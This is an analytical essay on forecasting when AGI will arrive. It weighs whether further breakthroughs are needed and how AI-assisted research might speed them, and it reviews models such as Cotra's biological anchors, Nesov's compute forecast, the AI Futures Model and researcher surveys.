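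If growth in the number of researchers has offset the rising difficulty of finding breakthroughs, the historical rate depends on that growth continuing. In chip-making, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that each doubling of chip density had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An AI company with 5,000 staff that grew 2.5-fold a year would have almost 200,000 after four years. Hiring can't continue at that rate for long, so a forecaster who expects breakthroughs to keep their old pace into the 2030s is probably assuming that AI will do much of the research.

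AI could supply the extra researchers. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if artificial researchers became as capable as human ones, growth in effective compute would let a company run 18 times as many of them in a little over a year. They note that this is slightly generous, because part of the growth comes from extra spending. With constant spending, better hardware and algorithms would take nearly two years to produce the same increase, which is still much less time than the chip industry took. The calculation applies only once AI is as good as a human researcher.

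### What AI has discovered in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can make discoveries comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked when each was resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four. Mentions measure attention, which is only loosely related to difficulty, but no flaw in the ranking could plausibly explain a jump of that size.

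The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with internal Claude models. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the proof came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Alpöge gave Claude more credit than himself.

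Counterexamples, which take less insight than general proofs, make up only about a fifth of AI results in two counts, and if anything a smaller share than among human results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 21% of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October as counterexamples.

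AI has also used methods that surprised experts. Claude proved Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation, and the computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools it chose. Shashua has a business interest in the comparison because he runs a company that uses AI to solve such problems, but his example is hard to dismiss as merely recombining standard techniques.

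In all these cases, people had already chosen the problem. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, worries that problems worth solving could become scarce. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 28 Fields Medal winners have warned that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions.

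The other big difference between mathematics and the search for a learning method is how easily results can be checked. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems, and they solved roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of compute. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole exercise cost at most $4 million, or about $11,000 per success. A low success rate is tolerable at that price because a correct proof can be recognised by checking it.

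To test a learning method, a developer has to train a reasonably large model with it, as Hassabis points out. If one test cost $1 million, 4,000 attempts would cost $4 billion. Failures would also be hard to interpret, because a good method can do badly with the wrong settings.

Continual learning is still one of the better problems for AI to work on, because people have already stated the problem and can test whether a model learns a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Success is much harder to define in advance for an ability like inventing scientific theories, so AI's record in mathematics is less encouraging there.

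### How much AI speeds up AI research

Engineers at AI companies report that coding agents have made them much more productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses such reports to estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by around 9% since coding agents appeared. The highest score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, so productivity would more than triple annually.

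Progress will not necessarily accelerate as a result, because each improvement in algorithms also makes the next one harder to find. The paper calculates that, with staff and chips held constant, a point would have to add at least 15% for AI progress to keep speeding itself up. It also finds evidence that the return has been rising, and does not rule out a return above 15% soon.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that companies may need more automation just to maintain their present pace. It also warns that the evidence comes mostly from researchers at companies that benefit from emphasising AI's contribution. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's recent pretraining gains therefore deserves some extra weight, because he gave automation the smaller part of the credit.

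Faster coding would lead to a new learning method only if somebody also chose the right experiments. Researchers call this judgement "taste". *TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts and expresses it as a multiplier on compute, because a laboratory that chooses its experiments well learns more from the same chips. The multiplier doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the capabilities index, which means it doubles about three times in a typical year.

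That is roughly 15% per point, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on experiments and lets AI direct a quarter of them. Better taste then adds about 2% per point, which raises the estimated 9% to 11%. If AI directed all the experiments, taste would add 7% or 8%, and the total would just pass the 15% threshold. These shares are invented, and *TasteVal* leaves some parts of research taste unmeasured. Still, how soon AI research speeds itself up may depend heavily on when companies trust models to choose experiments.

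AI's help will probably also be uneven. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will contribute most where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and less to designing new architectures. If a training run uses 100 units of compute and AI can improve only the steps that use 50 of them, even eliminating those steps would only double the run's efficiency. Progress would then slow until somebody improved the remaining steps. A new learning method is probably the kind of work AI helps with least, so companies could report large efficiency gains while making little progress toward the missing breakthrough.

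### Research that cannot be divided

A company with a million AI researchers might not be able to use them all. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues in this Epoch AI report that standard growth models overlook the problem. They allow for diminishing returns, but they still assume that each doubling of research input speeds up progress by a constant proportion, however large the input already is. Trammell adds a ceiling:

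effective research = the smaller of (research available, research that present tools can coordinate)

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 AI researchers, but its tools allow only 2,000 to work without duplicating one another. If each year the number of researchers grows tenfold and this limit triples, after two years the laboratory will have a million researchers but useful work for only 18,000. Its effective research will have grown ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

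Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI can do all the research.

| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research | It explodes, as the standard models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than the supply of research | It explodes more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

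The ceiling exists partly because some experiments have to wait for others. If a learning method needs eight rounds of testing and each takes six weeks, those rounds will take about eleven months however many chips the laboratory has. More chips let it test more variants in each round, which might save a round or two. Tests of continual learning could be especially slow if the model has to learn from real customers over several months.

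The other cause is coordination. Copies of one model can share code and experiment logs instantly, so Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time gain. But copies also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared biases are a particular worry for breakthroughs, because the right approach may be one that most researchers consider unpromising. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to think more differently from one another than human researchers do.

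Trammell does not estimate how fast the ceiling rises, so his argument is a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it later by any particular amount. He says the question has barely been studied, and he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

Other models assume diminishing returns to research compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace of progress. The number of AI systems doing research also depends on how much compute each one needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a more capable model does not by itself supply more research labour. If the new model needs ten times as much compute to run, a company can run only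 a tenth as many copies on the same chips.

### From a working idea to a full-size model

Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time scaling up and would not have to do so again. If somebody found a new approach in 2030, a leading laboratory could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. Reasoning models are evidence for his view, because OpenAI already had the chips and the pretrained model and could scale up the new training quickly.

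However, a new method may at first work too poorly to be worth scaling, as happened with human feedback and as Javed expects for continual learning. A reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments imagines a system that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. It would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that an employee learns from five or ten. Researchers might call it a breakthrough, but few companies would use it. If its efficiency tripled every year, about the usual rate of algorithmic progress, it would take just over four years to catch up with the employee.

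### When AI's help would arrive

AI can shorten the wait for a missing breakthrough only if it can help find it while still lacking the ability it would provide. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since the second AI would lack no important ability, any breakthrough needed to build it would have to come from people or weaker AI systems within that time for the estimate to hold.

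AI's help with research would also be greatest at the end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that, for the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the second milestone as at the first. Because the speed rises exponentially, it is only about three times as fast halfway between them. If AI progress stalled there for lack of an idea, the search for that idea would get only the smaller speedup.

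As an example with invented dates, suppose companies will have enough compute for AGI at the end of 2030. Suppose also that, starting at the end of 2026, people working at today's pace would need five years to find the missing idea and another year to make it work at full scale. AGI would then arrive at the end of 2032, two years later than if nothing were missing.

In the first case, the search requires the ability that AI lacks. Perhaps only a researcher who has spent months learning from failed experiments can find the idea, and a frozen model can't learn in that way. AI writes code for the project but doesn't shorten the search, so people find the idea at the end of 2031. Models that use it then speed up the final year of work, and AGI arrives in the middle of 2032, only six months sooner than it would have without AI.

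In the second case, AI only needs to be good at programming and running experiments to speed up the search, and it triples the speed from the start of 2028. By then, one of the five years of work is done. The remaining four take 16 months, so the idea arrives at the end of April 2029. It is ready to use a year later, before companies have enough compute, so AGI still arrives at the end of 2030, as it would if no idea had been missing.

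| Effect of AI on the search | Idea found | AGI | Delay compared with scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | End of 2031 | End of 2032 | 2 years |
| Helps only once the idea exists | End of 2031 | Mid-2032 | 18 months |
| Triples research effort, but the pace rises only 1.7-fold | April 2030 | April 2031 | 4 months |
| Triples the pace | April 2029 | End of 2030 | None |

The third row applies the rule that four times the input only doubles the pace. Even with that penalty, most of the delay disappears.

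AI's help would matter much more if AGI needed two ideas. If people took five years to find each idea and had to find them one after the other, AGI would come at the end of 2037 without AI's help. If AI tripled the pace from 2028, AGI would come around the end of 2031.

People who expect AI to automate AI research should therefore give less weight to whether an idea is missing when predicting a date. Amodei's forecast relies on models helping to build their successors, and the same models could look for new learning methods. If they turn out to be poor researchers, his predicted date will be too early as well.

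Which case is more likely may depend on the missing ability. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without continual learning, so a system can evidently make a major discovery on a well-defined problem without learning on the job. That makes the second case fairly plausible if the missing ability is continual learning. If it is choosing good questions or inventing new concepts, the first case seems more likely, because the search for the breakthrough would need that ability from the start.

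## Combining the scenarios into one forecast

A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs another breakthrough can still forecast when it will arrive. She picks a date and estimates the chance of AGI by then if scale is enough, if one breakthrough is missing, and if two are. She then averages the three estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks its scenario is. Few forecasters do this openly. Most treat breakthroughs as part of a growth trend or adjust for them by judgement at the end, and the choice of method can move the forecast by years.

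### A weighted sum

The chance of AGI within T years is

P = w₀S + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂

The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities that AGI needs zero, one or two further breakthroughs, and they add up to 1. S is the chance that AGI arrives within T years if scale is enough. B₁ is the chance that researchers make at least one breakthrough in that time, and B₂ is the chance that they make at least two.

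To calculate B₁ and B₂, suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. Cut the T years into n short intervals, each with a chance of rT/n of bringing one. The chance that no interval does is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of exactly one breakthrough is rT × e^(−rT). Subtracting these from 1 gives

B₁ = 1 − e^(−rT)

B₂ = 1 − e^(−rT)(1 + rT)

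The table applies the formulas to a five-year period, using invented inputs. AGI follows immediately after the last breakthrough it needs, except in the final column, where developers take a year to scale up the new idea.

| Breakthroughs needed | Weight | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.2, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One | 35% | 63% | 86% | 55% |
| Two | 25% | 26% | 59% | 19% |
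| **Chance of AGI within five years** | | **53%** | **69%** | **48%** |

The two rates are close to the strict and loose counts of breakthroughs since 2012. Because of the delay, the last breakthrough has to come within four years, so T is 4 in both formulas.

With these inputs, the rate matters more than the weights. Doubling the rate raises the total by 16 points. Raising the weight on "scale is enough" from 40% to 60%, and lowering the other two to 25% and 15%, raises the total by only three points. So disagreeing about whether AGI needs a breakthrough could have little effect on two people's five-year forecasts, which could still differ widely if they assume different rates.

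If only half of all breakthroughs supply something AGI still needs, r falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the total falls to 40%. But B₂ uses a rate of 0.2 breakthroughs a year for the whole field. If researchers look for two specific ideas in parallel, each at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of finding both within five years is 63% × 63%, or 40%, instead of 26%. That raises the total to 56%.

### Why waiting settles so little

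If five years pass without AGI, the forecaster updates each scenario's weight by multiplying it by the chance of that outcome under the scenario, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The table uses r = 0.2 and no delay.

| Breakthroughs needed | Old weight | Chance of no AGI in five years | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 0.160 | 34% |
| One | 35% | 37% | 0.129 | 27% |
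| Two | 25% | 74% | 0.184 | 39% |

Her confidence that scale is enough falls only from 40% to 34%. Five years without AGI does little to distinguish "none" from "one", because it was only slightly less likely under "one" than under "none".

A bolder forecast would be easier to test. If supporters of scale had given AGI a 95% chance of arriving within five years and it didn't arrive, the weight on their view would fall from 40% to 6%.

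In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) combined rival hypotheses in this way and found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was only weak evidence against its arrival by 2036. *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* gives an example where such evidence is strong. Someone in 1956 assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and 80% to a rule that gives it a 50% chance of arriving in the first year. By 2020, the probability that AGI is impossible has risen to 92%, because AGI would very likely have arrived by then if the rule were correct. If the rule had given AGI a 1% chance in the first year, the probability that AGI is impossible would still be below a third.

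Real forecasters have the same difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland publish forecasts together at the AI Futures Project, using the same model and mostly the same evidence. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that their dates had not moved closer together, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

A year without AGI can make a forecaster less certain about when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project explains that if AGI starts to look further away, the forecast probability spreads over more years, partly because compute and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly later on.

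She can learn more from evidence about particular abilities than from the passage of time. If models trained with today's methods became steadily better at retaining what they learn as they grew larger, that would favour the scenario in which AGI needs no more breakthroughs, well before AGI arrived.

### When the parts depend on each other

In the first table, AGI has a 63% chance of arriving within five years if it needs one breakthrough, but a 60% chance if scale is enough. This is odd, because needing a missing idea should not make AGI come sooner. It happens because the breakthrough scenarios ignore compute, as if a discovery could lead to AGI on any computer.

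Suppose instead that AGI needs both the ideas and enough compute, and that the chances of each arriving in time are independent. The chance in the one-breakthrough scenario becomes 60% × 63%, or 38%, and with two breakthroughs it becomes 16%. The total falls from 53% to 41%. This may be too pessimistic, because a better learning method might also reduce the compute AGI needs. Five years without AGI would also be slightly stronger evidence against "scale is enough" than before, lowering its weight to 27%.

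Compute and ideas are not really independent, however. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, and rapid progress attracts money for both. To include this, give even odds to a fast world and a slow one:

| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that compute is sufficient within five years | 80% | 40% |
| Breakthroughs a year | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of AGI within five years | 63% | 22% |

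The averages are still 60% and 0.2, and the overall chance of AGI is 43%, hardly different from before. But the forecast is less certain than that number suggests, because the chance depends heavily on which world is real. Five years without AGI would raise the probability of the slow world from 50% to 67%, so the forecaster would learn a fair amount about the pace of research but still know little about how many breakthroughs were missing.

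The rate r can also change over time. If AI speeds up research so that r starts at 0.2 and grows 20% a year, the expected number of breakthroughs in five years is 1.63 instead of 1. Using 1.63 in place of rT in the original formulas raises the total from 53% to 64%.

It might be more realistic to measure the rate of breakthroughs per unit of research effort than per year. Davidson treated the history of AI as a series of failed attempts to build AGI, each with the same unknown chance of success. If each year counts as one attempt and the starting chance is 1 in 300, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(300 + n). After 64 years, that was 1 in 364, which gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting attempts by growth in researcher-years doubled this to 8%, and counting them by growth in compute gave 15%, because both were growing fast. A constant yearly rate of breakthroughs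 is right only if rising difficulty cancels out this growth.

Davidson mixed these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central forecast of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. That looks much too low in late 2026. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers already were, and intended the result as a starting point for people to update.

### What slower growth in compute does to the yearly chance

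A single five-year figure also doesn't show how the chance of AGI changes from year to year. The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If scale is enough, this rate depends on how quickly companies try new amounts of compute.

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute has a 20% chance of producing AGI. When compute grows 3.55-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years and the hazard rate is about 12% a year. If growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 6.8 years and the hazard rate falls to about 3% a year.

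These growth rates come from *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post by Vladimir Nesov. He calculated that the largest training systems would grow about 160-fold in raw speed from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Part of this growth came from spending per system, which rose 2.35-fold a year. A system on that trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and about $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful by then. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

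Nesov gave his AGI forecast in an online discussion the same year. He assigned probabilities to ranges of compute and then worked out when companies would reach them. The last column of the table follows from his figures if "by about 2030" means by the end of 2029.

| Period | Probability that AGI arrives then | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2027 | 10% | 3.5% a year |
| 2028 to 2029 | 20% | 12% a year |
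| 2030 to 2045 | 50% | 7.5% a year |
| After 2045 | 20% | |

His median was about 2034. If he had spread the 50% evenly over 2030 to 2045, the median would have been about 2036, but he expected AGI to be more likely early in that period. By the early 2030s, developers would have had time to make good use of the available compute. If they still had not achieved AGI by then, he would start to doubt that this much compute was enough.

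His hazard rate falls less than in the simple example because he expected compute to grow 1,000-fold between 2030 and 2045, or nearly 1.6-fold a year, and allowed for the possibility that slow engineering work would pay off. A commenter on the post reached a similar growth rate by projecting chip production and efficiency. On that estimate, the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete by about 2045.

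Better methods would also partly offset the slowdown. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. If each tenfold increase in effective compute carried the same chance of AGI, the hazard rate would fall by about a third or slightly more. But algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, since researchers need compute for experiments. Another commenter guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

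Long lead times, as well as money, could cause a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the largest data centres take several years to build. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. As projects get bigger, companies have to commit money further ahead, before they know whether the previous generation of models was worth the cost.

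Nesov's forecast has no separate term for breakthroughs. He called continual learning (learning after release) the most glaring missing ability and thought two years might be enough to get a version of it working, but he warned that another missing piece might then become just as obvious. His probabilities already include his guesses about both. This makes the forecast easy to state, but readers can't tell how much it would change if continual learning turned out to be harder than he expected.

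### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to derive a date from compute is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the report in February 2026. The method has three steps:

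1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI, using several comparisons with biology. One uses the computing capacity of the human brain. Another counts the calculations in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, around 1e45 FLOP.
2. Give each comparison a weight and combine them into a probability distribution over the compute required.
3. Project the effective compute of the largest affordable training run. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the requirement is no higher than this.

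According to an earlier Astral Codex Ten review, the report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The 2026 review found that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency about tripled each year. She forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and the measured rate was 10.7-fold. If the gap to AGI was a factor of a trillion, closing it would take about 22 years at her rate and 12 at the measured one. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model, it gave an AGI date of 2030.

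Cotra's error came mainly from relying on one study of how much compute networks needed to match AlexNet. Researchers had already found most of the easy savings on that old task, while methods at the frontier were improving much faster. She acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least, but she used a single growth rate instead of a range, so her final distribution did not reflect that uncertainty.

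One commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that a better estimate would have changed the conclusion, arguing that social pressure may have favoured a respectable-sounding date and that Cotra could have adjusted other inputs to keep it. Scott Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and got nearly everything else right. The commenter answered that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she listed about five changes, none of them simply faster algorithmic progress. Those changes show that the model's inputs could be adjusted to give an earlier date, but not that she had chosen them to reach a later one.

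The treatment of breakthroughs is a more basic problem. Cotra distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible training task feasible, and she based her growth rate on steady improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who criticised the report at the time, expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that AI would come sooner than the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed early or because people would invent something better in the meantime.

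In the weighted sum, AGI has to wait for breakthroughs, whereas Yudkowsky's breakthrough is an alternative route to it. Suppose scale has a 60% chance of reaching AGI within five years, and a new approach that AGI doesn't strictly need has an independent 34% chance of getting there first or instead. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.40 × 0.66, or 74%. Using 74% for S in the original illustration raises the total from 53% to 58%. A forecaster who includes the delays from missing ideas but not the possible shortcuts will therefore tend to predict too late a date.

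Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's either/or argument was right, but that its first half is the one that has come true so far. He thinks the reasoning models of 2024 noticeably changed the trend, but not enough to count as the new approach Yudkowsky had in mind. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that longer thinking changed how performance depends on compute, the one relationship Cotra relied on. It cites GPT-5, which improved on GPT-4 without the usual 100-fold increase in compute. A commenter replied that longer thinking gave about two years of progress at almost no cost, but soon becomes too expensive to keep scaling.

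The same essay gives a good reason to be careful with averages. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. This doesn't hold if the error in one guess has no limit. If current methods can't produce some necessary ability at any practical scale, the compute requirement is effectively infinite, and no average of finite anchors will come close to it. In the weighted sum, w₁ and w₂ account for that possibility.

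Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. He is probably right about the arithmetic, but the estimate still depends on an assumption all the anchors share, that enough compute would produce AGI.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model forecasts when AI will automate coding, then how quickly automated research will lead to more capable systems. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's nearest equivalent to AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

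Like Cotra, the group projects effective compute and estimates how much a milestone requires, but it uses measurements of real models instead of biological comparisons. The original version used METR's time horizon, which is the length of programming task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), faster growth in this measure helped move Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

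It was never clear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo lowered his figure from three years to one, at 80% reliability, after seeing a single impressive model. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to set the requirement: AI company revenue and "coding uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers).

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in roughly spring 2028. However, present uplift is hard to measure. An internal Anthropic survey gave a factor of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like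 a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement makes it less likely that the dates result from a mistake in one kind of data. It is much weaker evidence that no breakthrough is missing, because each method extends a trend until it reaches a chosen level. If some necessary ability stopped improving, all three could be wrong together. The group also admits that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, although it tried to choose them before looking at the results.

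The model represents missing abilities mainly through the difficulty of coding tasks. As effective compute grows, the share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. A long tail of hard tasks can delay the Automated Coder, but the group set the curve's upper limit above 100%, so AI can always do all the tasks eventually. A curve that only approached 100% would always leave some important tasks that people do better, which the group considers unrealistic.

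A forecaster who believes that coding at a large company requires continual learning, and that present methods can't supply it, would make the curve level off below 100%. The Automated Coder would then not arrive until somebody changed the method. The model includes new ideas from software research only as gains in effective compute, so it can represent a delay better than a missing requirement.

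The forecasters partly correct for this by hand. For one of them, the model produced a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to assuming that something outside the model has about a 14% chance of blocking it until 2030 and about an 11% chance of blocking it until 2035. His reasons included alignment problems and unknown obstacles, so a missing breakthrough can account for only part of the change.

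Lifland also moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He has some evidence that this works. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, and he adjusted the forecast to 2030. By mid-2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. But such adjustments are hard for others to check. The AI Futures Project says that, outside the model, the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo is probably their intuitions about where progress in coding agents is heading.

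Since mid-2026, the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects regulation or deliberate delays should therefore forecast later dates than the model's.

### Event, trend or judgement

| Forecast | Result | Where breakthroughs enter |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with invented inputs | 53% within five years | Separate events at rate r |
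| Cotra, 2020 | Median 2052 for transformative AI | Mostly a smooth trend in effective compute |
| Nesov, 2025 | Median about 2034 | Judgement about each range of compute |
| AI Futures Model, mid-2026 | Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI under 2.5 years away | Smooth trend, then a judgement at the end |

Treating a breakthrough as a separate event shows where forecasters disagree. A reader who thinks continual learning is nearly solved can raise r, and one who thinks AGI needs three ideas can add a term. It is also the only one of these approaches in which adding compute to existing methods can fail to produce AGI. Its weakness is that estimates of the breakthrough rate differ widely. In a 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo guessed there was about an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. Another participant, who doubted that companies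 could integrate a new architecture quickly, put the chance at 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027. Over five years, these rates give a 34% and a 1.5% chance of such a breakthrough.

Forecasts that extend a smooth trend rely on much better data. Advances that seemed dramatic often look small against a trillionfold growth in effective compute. With one growth rate corrected, Cotra's model would have given a date close to present forecasts. Extending the trend is probably the best starting point for a milestone that depends on many partly interchangeable skills, such as completing most paid tasks. It works badly for an ability that every model lacks, because there is no trend to extend.

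A forecaster can use judgement to account for evidence that does not fit in a model, such as a promising experiment or a rumour from a laboratory. Lifland's correction seems to have improved his forecast. But judgement can also hide a guess that the forecaster would find hard to defend in writing. She can reduce that risk by stating the forecast before and after the adjustment, as the AI Futures Project does, and by saying how much of the change is due to the possibility of a missing breakthrough.

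A forecaster who combines the approaches may count the same discovery twice. If she estimates S by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index to 2031, she already assumes some new methods, because the present trend began with o1. Her rate r should then cover only discoveries that the trend would not bring, such as a method for lasting learning if scores on the index can keep rising without one. If she also counts every new training method in r, her forecast will be too early.

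## What surveys, prediction markets and named forecasters say

The weights in a combined forecast can be based on the opinions of people who study AI. Several groups have asked researchers when AGI will arrive and, in two surveys, whether current methods can produce it.

### Surveys that ask about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) took this as support for Yann LeCun, who had recently said scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. AAAI's question was broader than LeCun's claim about language models, because it covered every current approach.

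The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research group, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. AAAI's panel worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so respondents had seen at most the first reasoning models.

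Another answer suggests the sample was too pessimistic about neural networks. Of those who answered the question about reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules. Language models have since proved famous conjectures, and symbolic software apparently served mainly to check the proofs. The respondents could still be right about reasoning outside mathematics.

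"Unlikely" also covers a wide range of views. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance that AGI needs no further breakthrough would probably answer "unlikely". She would still give a 53% chance of AGI within five years, using the invented inputs from earlier.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research directly about breakthroughs. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article by Playtech, reports that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. The 52% can't be compared with the 76% who doubted scaling in AAAI's survey a year and a half earlier, because the questions were too different. Many of those who chose "might be" could have answered "unlikely" in AAAI's survey. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of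 error of about ten points, and this one was probably not random.

The Cybernews survey is also more useful because the people who were asked about a breakthrough gave dates for AGI too. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The percentages correspond to 23 people who said AGI already exists, 25 who expected it within two years and 20 who expected it in three to five years, or 68 in total. Fifty-four people said AGI needs a breakthrough. These two groups add up to 122, but only 103 people answered, so at least 19 must be in both. If nobody said both that AGI exists and that it still needs a breakthrough, those 19 expect the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

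So at least a third of the people who think a breakthrough is missing also expect AGI soon. These views are consistent, because at historical rates the chance of at least one breakthrough in five years is between 63% and 86%, and AI might now speed up the search.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016 with almost the same questions. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

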